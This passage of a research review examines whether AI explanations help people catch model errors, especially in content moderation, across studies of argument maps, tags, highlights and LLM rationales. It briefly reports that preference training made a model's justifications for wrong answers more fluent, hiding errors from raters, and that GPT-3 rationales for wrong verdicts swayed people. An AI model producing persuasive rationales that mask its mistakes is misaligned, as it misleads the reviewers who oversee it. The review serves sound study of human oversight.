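| Error correction | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Appropriate trust | no significant change | −16.5 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Rating of the effort required | +0.53 | +0.94 |

The map helped readers find mistakes in the reasoning on verbal problems, because a bad inference had its own box and line. The benefit came entirely from the hard problems, where over-trust fell by about 20 points. This benefit also seemed to come mainly from people who enjoy effortful thinking, as in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment.

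The map's net benefit was smaller than the 14.4-point fall in over-trust suggests, because over-trust was possible only on the five problems where the AI was wrong. The published coefficients imply that under-trust rose by about 2.6 points on the other ten, and that appropriate trust rose by only about 3 points overall. Neither change was significant. If those estimates held at other error rates, the map would stop helping once the AI was right about 85 per cent of the time, where 14.4 × (1 − *p*) = 2.6 × *p* and *p* is the share of AI answers that are right. As with the displays in the DeepMind study, the best choice could depend on the mix of cases in the queue.

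On visual problems, the map replaced shapes with statements about shapes. Readers had to keep the grid in mind while they worked through the boxes, and several asked for marks on the picture itself. Map readers also spent less time on each problem, 28.2 seconds compared with 36.7 for text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the map gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking. That could explain why they corrected fewer errors. It less obviously explains why they rejected more right answers, though some may have been confused.

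Participants rated progressive disclosure, which let them open and close the map's branches, 5.66 out of 7 for helpfulness, the highest of the map's four main features. But nobody had a map that stayed fully open, so the experiment can't show whether the closed branches helped people, made no difference or hid errors from them. The map also differed from the text in its colours and shortened wording, and any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

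### Interacting with the model or with its reasoning

Besides letting people open and close branches, an explanation can be interactive in an older way, by letting them experiment with the model. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tried this with three tasks: predicting whether defendants would reoffend, predicting whether defendants would break the terms of their release, and guessing people's professions from short biographies. Each task had 1,296 participants.

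With static explanations, participants saw the features that had influenced the prediction highlighted in colour. With interactive ones, they could also change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography, and watch the prediction change. The interactive explanations did not make their decisions more accurate or reduce over-reliance, but more people found the AI's help useful in the two tasks about defendants. In a pilot study, one participant said of the controls, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

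Fok and Weld's argument explains this result. Moving a slider shows how the model treats age, not whether this defendant will reoffend. The interaction may even have done harm, because people who used it were more likely to name age, race, or other demographic features as important to their own decisions.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the reasoning interactive instead. They gave 125 students worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, and the students could check each step by doing the sum. Each student used one of four formats: ordinary text, highlighted text shown one step at a time, steps laid out like lines of computer code, or steps drawn as a graph. The three interactive formats also kept the problem in view, summarised its key facts and gave each quantity its own colour.

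| | Text | Step by step | Code-like | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the solution correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Found the wrong step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than text on both measures of accuracy, but they did not differ significantly from one another in how accurately people judged solutions. No two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a mistake, so the comparisons between pairs of formats are safer to rely on.

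A more serious problem is that nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group did on average. The experiment therefore reveals little about false alarms. How often students found the wrong step is better evidence, because they couldn't find it by rejecting everything.

Zhou and colleagues cite Springer and Whittaker's work on progressive disclosure as the inspiration for showing one step at a time. The code-like format was the only interactive one that didn't do this, and it did about as well as the other two. This is weak evidence, since the formats differed in many other ways, but it doesn't suggest that showing steps one at a time caused the improvement.

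Showing detail in stages may help with goals other than catching errors. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a system that divides a long chain of thought into phases and shows the detail on request. In a study of 18 people, the system improved their summaries of the model's strategy and reduced their workload compared with the raw text. However, a reviewer who summarizes a strategy well could still miss a faulty step in it.

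### Preference is a poor guide

People often like a display for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants were less satisfied with the map where it reduced over-trust and more satisfied where it made their decisions worse. A map that exposes mistakes makes the AI look bad and gives the reader more to do. One participant complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," but that difficulty is useful to a reviewer when the logic is bad.

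Trust ratings can mislead in the same way. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who read justifications caught the fewest errors but gave the AI the highest rating for trustworthiness, 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 from those who had the article and 4.3 from those who had the passages. All three groups checked answers with the same error rate.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to check solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. The most popular format, with 13 votes, had a plan followed by the steps that carried it out. People using it found the wrong step in 57.1 per cent of the faulty solutions and reported errors in 19.2 per cent of the correct ones. With plain step-by-step text, which got 11 votes, they found the wrong step in 95.5 per cent of the faulty solutions and reported errors in 7.7 per cent of the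 correct ones.

Participants most often named another format, which splits a problem into smaller ones, as the best for locating errors. It did well on faulty solutions, at 90.5 per cent, but had the highest false-alarm rate, at 20.8 per cent. A moderator who raised false alarms that often would overturn correct verdicts.

The study is small. Each person checked only one solution per format for errors, and the favourite format beat plain text by two votes. The study also used different prompts to produce the formats, so their content and length varied, whereas Zhou and colleagues presented the same reasoning in different layouts. That may be why plain text did best in one study and worst in the other.

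People sometimes prefer the most accurate display. Zhou and colleagues' graph had both the highest accuracy and the highest satisfaction ratings. But a platform can't know in advance whether its moderators' favourite display is also the most accurate, so it has to count the errors they catch and the correct verdicts they overturn.

The problem may also affect how companies train models. Zhu and colleagues followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. Raters became worse at spotting its arithmetic mistakes after a stage that taught it to produce the answers people preferred. The researchers suggest that training had made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent, which removed clues to the errors.

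### Matching the detail to the check

The form of an explanation should depend on what the reviewer has to verify. These pairings for moderation are inferences from experiments on other tasks:

| What the moderator has to check | Detail that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether a quotation or factual claim is accurate | The passage in the source |
| Whether the conversation changes the meaning | The thread, including the replies around the post |
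| Whether a rule and its exceptions apply | A map or list with a branch for each condition |
| Whether a picture shows what the AI says it shows | Marks on the picture |

A reviewer may need more than one form of detail to check a single post. The café post, for example, requires both the thread and the exception. The remark about things crawling out of the walls requires the thread, but an argument map would add little to one short inference. A map might help with a long complaint that quotes someone else's insult to criticise it, because the verdict depends on how several statements fit together. For a meme, a map of the AI's reasoning could repeat the mismatch in Wang and colleagues' visual problems, even if the moderators liked it.

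A map also can't supply a fact that the model never received. Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues examined 60 maps that supported wrong answers. Half contained a faulty conclusion and 43 per cent contained false or invented evidence, and a reader might notice either error in a box. In 17 per cent, essential evidence was missing, which is harder to spot because there is no box to inspect.

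A designer could partly solve this by building the map from the rule instead of from the model's rationale. Rule 4 would then always produce a branch labelled "Does the author belong to the group?", even when the model had ignored the exception. If the model had no information about the author, the branch would be empty, and the moderator would know what to look for in the thread. The branch should start open, because closing it would hide the part of the map most likely to lead the moderator to overturn the verdict.

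## Do explanations help people who moderate content?

Few published experiments on explanations involve professional moderators. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, ran one with 25 moderators at Snapchat, who judged 2,400 posts each. Every moderator worked in three settings, with 800 posts in each:

- The screen showed only the post.
- The screen also showed the rule that the post had supposedly broken. This is a *generic explanation*, because the same text would appear with any post under that rule.
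- The screen marked parts of the post and labelled their role under the rule. This is a *structured explanation*.

For the café post, the generic explanation would be the text of rule 4. The structured one would tag "pensioners" as both the target and the protected characteristic, and "like seagulls" as a dehumanising comparison.

The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the posts among them so that no setting had easier posts. They asked moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, and told them the system was recording their times. Afterwards the moderators completed a survey.

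| | Rule | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Change in seconds per post | +0.02 (± 0.32) | −1.34 (± 0.32) |
| Moderators who became faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became slower | 28% | 12% |
| Used the explanation consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored it | 12% | 8% |
| Preferred this kind of explanation | 8% | 84% |

Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved about 7.4 per cent of their time. Over 10,000 posts, that is about 3 hours 43 minutes out of 50 hours. If ± 0.32 seconds is a standard error, as the significance test implies, the true saving is probably between 2 and 5.5 hours.

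A platform could use that time to review more posts or to check posts more carefully. If reading a thread takes eight seconds, saving 1.34 seconds per post would free enough time to read the thread for one post in six.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed moderators' accuracy, even when the explanation was wrong. Among moderators who saw only the post, accuracy ranged from 73 to 92 per cent. Accuracy was measured against crowd workers' answers, but platforms treat their professional moderators as the authority, so some recorded mistakes may have been cases where the moderator was right.

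### Who became faster?

Without explanations, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. With tags, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, three became slower and 13 did not change. One of the three who slowed down said they had ignored the tags.

The later a moderator saw the tags, the more likely they were to speed up (r = 0.66). Of the nine moderators who saw the tags in their first 800 posts, two became faster and three slower. Of the other 16, seven became faster and none slower. The moderators may have needed time to adjust to the posts, which nearly half of them said differed from the ones they usually review, for example in slang and topics.

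Practice can't easily explain the average time saved, because each setting came first for about a third of the moderators. But a platform that measured its moderators' speed for a month and then switched on the tags could mistake speed gained from practice for a benefit of the tags.

Moderators complained that some tags were wrong and that they sometimes still had to read the whole post to understand the marked words. They also said that their doubts in regular work usually came from slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context. A tag doesn't explain any of these, though a dictionary entry might explain the slang.

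The Snapchat experiment presented each post on its own, so it can't show how tags affect moderators who also need to read a thread, as they do for the café post.

### People made the tags

The tags in the experiment came from PLEAD, a collection of 3,535 posts tagged by crowd workers. Calabrese and colleagues then simulated a system that makes mistakes. In each setting, 80 per cent of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations, 10 per cent were hateful but had wrong explanations, and 10 per cent did not break the rules. In one harmless post, a woman repeats an insult to women and then tells the speaker to shut up. The researchers removed the tag that marked her disagreement, so the remaining tags presented the insult as her own view.

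They didn't use a real model because the best one available had an F1 score of only 52.96 per cent. F1 combines precision with *recall*, the share of the correct items that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score comes from *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022), which also introduced PLEAD. The model arranged its tags in a tree, and the score measures how many branches matched the human version. The whole tree matched for only about 14 per cent of posts, so the score does not mean that 53 per cent of the explanations were right.

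A mismatch isn't always an error, though. In one post that attacked gay people in two ways, annotators tagged different phrases as the derogatory opinion, and both choices were valid. When the researchers scored one person's tags against other people's, the result for non-hateful posts was only 61.5 per cent. The posts were also unusually difficult, because people had written them to fool a hate speech classifier. The model's F1 was 74.8 per cent on the simpler question of whether a post was hateful.

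### What can current models do?

Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so the 53 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well they could tag posts now. Studies from 2026 mostly measure whether models reach the right verdict. Majumdar and colleagues found low precision on random Bluesky posts, which shows that false alarms remain common. Their benchmark lacks labels from expert moderators.

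*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar problem on Twitter. In every language studied, fully automated moderation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss a substantial share of hate speech. The false alarms were mainly profane or aggressive posts that did not target a protected group. Such posts made up, on average, 38 per cent of the tweets that the model rated most hateful (the top 0.5 per cent).

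Tags could help moderators catch this kind of error. If a system has to tag the protected group that a post attacks, the tag should be empty when the post is merely rude. A moderator could quickly notice the empty tag, unless the model had filled in a group that the post didn't attack.

Another approach is to train a classifier to rely on the words that people consider hateful. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a method that penalises the model when the words that influence its decisions differ from those that human annotators marked. The method improved the match, but that doesn't necessarily help a moderator catch errors.

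The queue in the Snapchat experiment was also more accurate than those on many platforms. Nine of every ten posts broke the rules, compared with 55 of every 100 flagged posts in the café example. Calabrese and colleagues worried that even a few obvious errors would lead moderators to ignore the explanations, so they edited the false tags to make them plausible. If a real system often made obvious errors, moderators might ignore its explanations and no longer save time.

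### Tags and keywords from an AI

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested machine-made tags in *Hate Explained*. They had GPT-4o tag a set of posts, then used the results to train a smaller model to tag new posts. The smaller model's *intent tags* marked words that expressed, for example, a threat or a derogatory opinion. Its *group tags* marked mentions of social groups.

The researchers recruited 100 online workers, who judged about 63 posts each. Five senior moderators had chosen the posts, keeping only those on which at least four of them agreed. The experiment had seven settings, including versions with random highlights and random confidence scores.

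| What people saw with the post | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 40 |
| AI's confidence | 71% | 32 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 34 |

The content of the intent tags must have mattered, because random intent tags slowed people down even more than real ones and did not make them more accurate. This rules out the explanation that the real tags succeeded simply because any marks on a post make people slow down and think harder.

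Carvallo and colleagues say that intent tags let people outperform the classifier by 12.9 per cent. This is a relative figure. People scored 79 per cent and the classifier 70, a difference of nine percentage points.

People could not tell useful confidence scores from useless ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI's real confidence scores 3.08 and random numbers 3.12. A moderator who sees "0.62" beside a verdict may also be unable to tell whether the number is meaningful.

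Google tested a simpler display with its own moderators. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for a verdict and the keywords that explained it, then highlighted those words in the posts. Over two weeks, the moderators' precision was 11 percentage points higher and their recall 9 points higher than in the previous two weeks. Their speed did not change significantly.

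This is the only experiment here that used a live moderation queue, so its result deserves attention. But the moderators had volunteered to use the feature, and no comparison group worked without it during the same two weeks. The posts may have become easier to judge, or the volunteers may have taken more care because they were trying something new. Each period also included only a little over 500 posts.

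### Highlights without labels

Other studies of highlights were less encouraging. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) gave people advice from an unreliable classifier. Highlighting the words behind its predictions made the task less demanding but did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they agreed with the classifier.

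The highlights in that experiment showed which words had influenced a classifier. Google's keywords came from a model given a version of the policy, and Carvallo and colleagues' intent tags also named the kind of hate. This may be why the keywords and tags helped more, although the experiments also used different people and posts.

Highlights may still help moderators in another way. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 online workers to review 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. One group saw only the tweets, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw a *counterfactual explanation*, which was the same tweet changed slightly so that the classifier no longer flagged it.

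Before and after the task, participants rated six negative feelings, such as anger and sadness, from 1 to 5. The total rose by 3.4 points for people without explanations but only 1.7 for people who saw highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at the highlighted words without taking in the whole sentence. That might protect moderators from some distress, but it could also make them miss the context that makes a post harmless.

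People who had seen counterfactuals agreed more with prejudiced statements afterwards than people who had seen no explanation. One counterfactual only removed a hashtag from a tweet, which the classifier then accepted even though it was still arguably hateful. The researchers think such examples may have made prejudice seem acceptable.

Neither explanation produced good decisions. Half of the flagged tweets were not hateful, so a person who agreed with every flag would have scored 50 per cent. People with highlights scored 47.6 per cent and people with counterfactuals scored 46.5. Nguyen and colleagues report the difference between the two groups as significant, but the published averages and spreads imply an effect less than a third of the size they give.

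### Stating what a post implies

Highlights are less useful when the harm is implied. The reply "They're crawling out of the walls again" names no group and contains no insult, so a moderator may need a sentence explaining that it compares people to pests.

*BiasX* (2023) describes an experiment with this kind of explanation. The explanation names the group that a post targets and states the implied stereotype. For a harmless post, it gives the reason the post only seems toxic, for example that it contains swearing but no prejudice.

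The 454 participants were online workers playing the role of moderators. Each judged the same 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten toxic ones that a classifier had missed, and ten harmless ones that it had flagged as toxic. Some participants saw no explanations, some saw only the name of the targeted group, some saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, and the rest saw explanations written by the researchers.

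The expert-written explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the hard toxic posts and 7.7 on the hard harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts. The next table shows a possible reason for the difference.

| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations that were right | Accuracy with GPT-3.5 explanations | Accuracy with expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
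| Hard toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

GPT-3.5 was wrong about four of the ten hard toxic posts. It described one of them as harmless, and 39.8 per cent of the people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of people without help. On another post, which implied a stereotype about transgender people, a good GPT-3.5 explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 percentage points, slightly more than the expert's explanation did.

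If a correct GPT-3.5 explanation had helped as much as an expert's, the six correct ones would have raised average accuracy by roughly 0.6 × 7.2 = 4.3 points. The actual gain was 2.4 points, so each of the four wrong ones would have lowered accuracy on its post by nearly five points. The figures are not precise enough to rely on this estimate. The reported gains put the experts 4.8 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on hard toxic posts, but the table puts them 7.7 points ahead.

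Both kinds of full explanation added four to five seconds per post. So did the name of the targeted group, even though it was only a word or two. That label didn't improve accuracy, and 56 per cent of the people who saw it found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw full explanations. Carvallo and colleagues' group tags were similarly disappointing. A moderator who sees only "target: migrants" still has to work out what the post says about migrants.

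### Explanations that argue for the wrong verdict

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested how far a bad explanation can mislead people. They recruited 2,400 online workers to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Some read a GPT-3 explanation arguing that the tweet was hateful, some read one arguing that it was not, and some read both side by side.

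| Explanation | Average rating of harmless tweets | Average rating of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| "Hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| "Not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Explanations arguing that a harmless tweet was hateful raised its rating by about half a point, and explanations arguing that a hateful tweet was harmless lowered it by almost as much. For roughly 20 per cent of tweets, the majority verdict of people who saw an explanation differed from that of people who saw none. Wang and colleagues count these tweets as misclassified because of the explanations. But each verdict came from only three people, and different people took part each time, so some verdicts would probably have changed anyway.

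The researchers also had GPT-3 argue step by step, and these longer arguments were less misleading on average. A short argument for the wrong side changed the ratings by 0.48 points for harmless tweets and 0.39 for hateful ones. With step-by-step arguments, the changes were 0.09 and 0.15, and neither was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 needed convoluted reasoning to defend a bad conclusion, and that readers noticed. Current models write more convincingly, so their step-by-step arguments may not be any less misleading than short ones.

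In another version, GPT-3 described the context of each tweet without classifying the tweet as hateful or not. Its description of a tweet about banning Nazis mentioned a recent controversy at Twitter, which must have been a guess because the model's only input was the tweet. These descriptions also changed some verdicts. A moderation tool that labeled such text "context" would present a rationale as if it were evidence.

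AI suggestions can influence people even when they come without explanations. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label the themes in quotes from community conversations. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggested labels. When the researchers used those workers' labels to grade the model, its score went up.

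The same thing could happen on a platform that calculates its AI's precision from moderators' decisions. If moderators see the verdict and tend to accept it, the AI will seem more accurate than it is. In the café example, moderators might have cleared more than 45 of the 100 flagged posts if they had not seen the verdict. A platform could check by having some moderators judge a sample of posts without seeing the verdict.

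### Why the results differ

The table compares the main results on explanations that support a single verdict.

| Explanation | Reviewers | Posts | Change in accuracy | Change in time per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | Snapchat moderators | Written to fool a classifier | Not significant | Not significant |
| Tags made by people | Snapchat moderators | Written to fool a classifier | Not significant | −1.3 seconds |
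| Keywords from an AI | Google moderators | Live queue | Precision +11 points, recall +9 | Not significant |
| Intent tags from an AI | Online workers | Chosen by senior moderators | +12 points | +6 seconds |
| Expert-written implications | Online workers | Toxic posts that a classifier missed | +7.2 points | +4 to 5 seconds |
| GPT-3.5's implications | Online workers | Toxic posts that a classifier missed | +2.4 points | +4 to 5 seconds |

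Explanations slowed down online workers but not professional moderators. Professionals already know the rules, so a tag may just direct them to the right words. Online workers who have just learned the rules have more to gain from an explanation but need more time to take it in. The experiments can't confirm this, because none of them tested both groups with the same explanations and posts.

The difficulty of a post also matters. In the *BiasX* experiment, people judged easy posts almost perfectly with either kind of full explanation, so better explanations could add little. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that language models handle easy cases quickly and give human experts good reasons on hard ones. That division fits these results, but it depends on identifying the hard cases. The hard posts in *BiasX* were hard partly because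 a classifier had misclassified them, and a platform doesn't know in advance which posts its classifier will get wrong.

Preferences matched performance better here than in some other experiments. Snapchat's moderators preferred the tags that made them faster, and Carvallo and colleagues' participants gave the highest ratings to the intent tags that made them most accurate.

### What should come first?

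Labelled tags are the strongest candidate for the first layer when a post's meaning is in its words. They saved professionals time and made online workers more accurate. A tag naming the targeted group should appear with one for what the post says about that group, because naming the group alone did not help. Apart from Google's trial, the evidence for unlabelled highlights is weaker.

Showing the text of the rule did not make Snapchat's moderators faster or measurably slower. Most of them ignored it until they were in doubt. Hiding it behind a button would therefore save them little or no time and would add a click whenever they needed it. This applies to a paragraph on the screen, but a policy of several thousand words has to stay behind a link.

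A written rationale suits posts with an implied meaning, but a wrong one can mislead people. If a platform doesn't know how often its rationales are right, Wang and colleagues' results support showing an argument for each side. Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on reporting illegal content also supports this, because people resisted the AI's errors better when they saw several arguments. That experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers excluded some people for reporting harmless posts.

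Balanced arguments take longer to read, so Sekwenz and colleagues suggest reserving them for uncertain or high-risk cases. One possible trigger is a conflict between the person's choice and the AI's. For example, if a moderator decided to allow the café post and the AI chose to remove it, the moderator could see the arguments for and against removal. But this trigger would miss cases where the moderator and the AI made the same mistake.

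None of these experiments compared explanations that moderators open one layer at a time with the same material shown all at once. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' longest explanations, which gave step-by-step arguments for both sides and averaged 173 words. Some of them ran off the bottom of a phone screen, and 69 of the 300 people who received these explanations did not scroll down to read the rest.

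When the researchers removed those 69 people's ratings, the number of misclassified tweets fell. They suspect some people read only the first argument, which said the tweet was hateful. The people who scrolled may also have been more careful in general, so the hidden text may not have caused the difference. Still, almost a quarter of participants missed part of an explanation that they could have reached without pressing a button.

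## How do layers fit into a moderation queue and its appeals?

A platform may make more than one decision about the same post. An AI system can act first, a moderator can review its verdict, a specialist can take over a difficult case, and the author can appeal. The people at each step have different amounts of time and need different layers of explanation.

The table follows the café post, in which a pensioner compares pensioners to seagulls and the AI wrongly flags the post under rule 4. The times are illustrative, although 20 seconds is close to the 18-second average for Snapchat's moderators.

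| Step | Who decides | Time | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | The AI, within limits that people set | None | The AI's record on similar posts, for the people who set the limits |
| First review | A moderator | 20 seconds | Tags for the target and the comparison, and the thread |
| Escalation | A specialist in the policy or the region | 10 minutes | The whole rule, the thread, the background and the case for each side |
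| Appeal | Another moderator | 5 minutes | The author's complaint, the rule and the thread, then the first decision and its reasons |

The case can end at any step. If the first moderator notices the walking club in the thread, the post stays up and nobody else has to review it. If the moderator misses it and confidently removes the post, nobody has a reason to escalate the case, and probably only an appeal can correct the error.

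### Which posts should the AI handle alone?

A platform could let the AI act alone whenever its confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.95, though a confident verdict can still be wrong. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) propose that people decide in advance where the AI is reliable.

In their tool, a person searches for a keyword, reads comments that contain it and sees which ones the model considers toxic. If the model seems reliable for that word, the person adds the word to a list. The AI then acts only on comments that it judges toxic and that contain a listed word. Moderators or another model handle the rest. A moderator might list a slur that has no innocent meaning, but leave out "seagulls" after seeing the model flag complaints about seagulls stealing chips.

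Lai and colleagues tested this with 240 online workers. Some saw nothing from the AI and wrote plain keyword rules, which report every comment containing a chosen keyword. The others saw the model's verdicts, and some of them also saw highlights of the words behind each verdict, with or without a list of the words the model relied on most.

On comments similar to its training data, the model did better under people's rules than either the model alone or the plain keyword rules, a result called complementary performance. On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, people's rules still improved the model, but the plain keyword rules did better still.

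Explanations helped people find good rules more efficiently. They may be more useful for this than for reviewing single posts, because highlights on fifty posts could show that the model flags "seagulls" wherever the word appears.

Before choosing such rules, a platform needs to know how the model behaves on its own posts. When Lai and colleagues ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. Keyword lists also can't help with posts such as "They're crawling out of the walls again", in which no word is offensive on its own.

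Another method is to let several models vote. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for moderators judging comments from an unfamiliar culture. Three copies of GPT-4o judge each comment. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, three people decide by majority vote. The researchers tried it on 171 Korean comments, with two reviewers from Indonesia and one from Germany.

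| | Comments | GPT-4o alone, correct | LLM-C3MOD, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agreed, so the AI decided | 143 | about 103 | 112 |
| Models disagreed, so people decided | 28 | about 19 | 21 |
| All | 171 | about 122 | 133 |

The system reduced the number of comments that people had to review by 84 per cent, and raised accuracy from 71 to 78 per cent. Most of the gain came from comments that no person saw. On the disputed ones, people got only about two more right than GPT-4o did alone. (The paper's text puts GPT-4o's accuracy on these at 43 per cent, but its results table says 67. The lower figure matches the score of one of the three copies inside the system.)

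All three copies were wrong on 31 of the 38 comments that the system got wrong, and no reviewer had a chance to catch those 31 errors. A platform that uses voting or keyword rules should therefore send moderators a random sample of the posts that the AI handled alone. Otherwise, it will learn about these errors mainly from users who complain.

### The first review

A moderator with 20 seconds has time for perhaps one or two layers. Labelled tags can be the first layer for a short post whose meaning is in its words, but a long video needs a different first layer because the moderator can't watch it all.

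*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google researchers used models to predict which segments of a video probably break which policy. Reviewers see these segments as hints and confirm or correct them, and the corrections help to retrain the models. In the experiments, reviewers made better decisions and marked violations in more detail in about the same time. But if reviewers tend to accept wrong hints, retraining will reinforce the models' mistakes.

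*Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Meske and Bunde, 2022) develops general principles for screens that help moderators review hate speech. Meske and Bunde evaluated design options with 641 people over three rounds. Explanations affected how much effort people thought the task took, how informative they found the tool and how much they trusted it. These results describe people's impressions of the interface, not how many errors they caught.

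MoMoE, a moderation system for Reddit, adds an explanation to each verdict. It combines several small language models, which Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, call experts. In one version, seven experts each learned from the removal decisions of a different community, such as r/AskHistorians or r/politics. In the other, five experts each learned about one kind of violation, such as incivility or spam. For each new comment, the system works in four steps:

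1. It gives each expert a weight, based on how closely the comment resembles that expert's training data.
2. The experts with the highest weights each predict whether the comment should come down.
3. The system combines their predictions.
4. GPT-4o writes an explanation of the outcome for the moderator.

Suppose three experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third favour removal. One way to combine them is to multiply each weight by 1 for removal or 0 for keeping the comment, then add the results:

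0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

This value is above the 0.5 threshold, so the verdict is removal. Because the verdict is a calculation, the explanation can be checked against it. Goyal and colleagues inspected the explanations by hand and found that they reliably reflected how the system reached its decisions.

That makes them faithful to the vote, but they may not help moderators catch errors. A moderator might learn that the expert trained on r/politics had the most influence on the decision, and discount its vote because their own community tolerates ruder arguments. The moderator can't tell from the vote why that expert flagged the comment, or whether the thread changes the comment's meaning. The verdicts were also often wrong. On 30 communities outside the training data, the best versions had F1 scores of 0.72 with community experts and 0.67 with violation experts.

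### Softening the post itself

The material on the first screen can harm moderators as well as inform them. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a system designed to protect moderators from distress, applies progressive disclosure to the post. It covers the name of the targeted group with a grey box and rewrites offensive phrases in milder words. The moderator can click on either to see the original.

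The researchers asked 80 people to judge comments from a Korean collection as moderators of an imaginary news site. They split the participants into four groups: one read the original comments, one read comments with the target hidden, one read comments with milder wording, and one used the full system with its clickable originals.

Accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent in every group. Recall was slightly higher in the two groups that read softened versions, so hiding the insults did not make people miss more hate speech. But participants who used the softened versions were no less tired and had no fewer negative feelings afterwards than those who read the originals. In interviews, they still described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the hateful content.

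Comparing the full HateBuffer system with the original comments is close to comparing staged display with showing everything at once. Staging did not clearly improve or reduce accuracy here. But HateBuffer delayed showing parts of the post rather than parts of an explanation, and it also changed the wording people read first.

People who read softened comments rated the hate as less severe, which would matter on a platform that removes severe posts and only labels milder ones. Hiding the target would also be awkward for the café post, because a moderator would have to uncover "pensioners" before noticing that the author might be one.

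### Two reviewers and 45 flags

One difficult moderation case began in May 2023, when a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a Facebook video of a politician speaking in parliament. He described what he called an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to control the Nile's flooding. He also recalled saying that Pakistan would not heal until it "hanged" public officials, including members of the military, and he included himself among those who deserved it.

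Between June and September, Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). Moderators reviewed two of these flags. The first moderator found no violation, and the second decided the post broke the rule against violence and incitement.

The post stayed up while it waited for another review because the outlet was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts additional review. Specialists in the policy and the subject then cleared it. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation decisions independently, and in April 2024 the Board agreed that the post should stay up.

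The words "hanged" and "public officials" point towards a violation, so tags on them would have supported the second moderator's mistake. A video hint that led straight to that passage could have done the same. The Board relied on other facts:

- A news outlet had posted the speech to inform people, and Meta's rules allowed posts that raise awareness.
- The caption described the strong reaction in parliament and did not endorse the politician.
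- The politician named no specific targets, and the rest of the speech called for officials to be accountable.
- Experts told the Board that Pakistani politicians often use highly charged language to draw attention to an issue.

A moderator can check the source and the caption in seconds, so the first screen should show both. Watching the whole speech takes longer, and judging how politicians in Pakistan usually talk takes knowledge that the moderator may not have. These are good reasons to escalate a case like this one.

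When the outlet posted the video, the exception for raising awareness appeared only in Meta's internal guidance for reviewers, so an explanation that quoted the public rule would have left out the reason the post was cleared. Meta has since published the exception.

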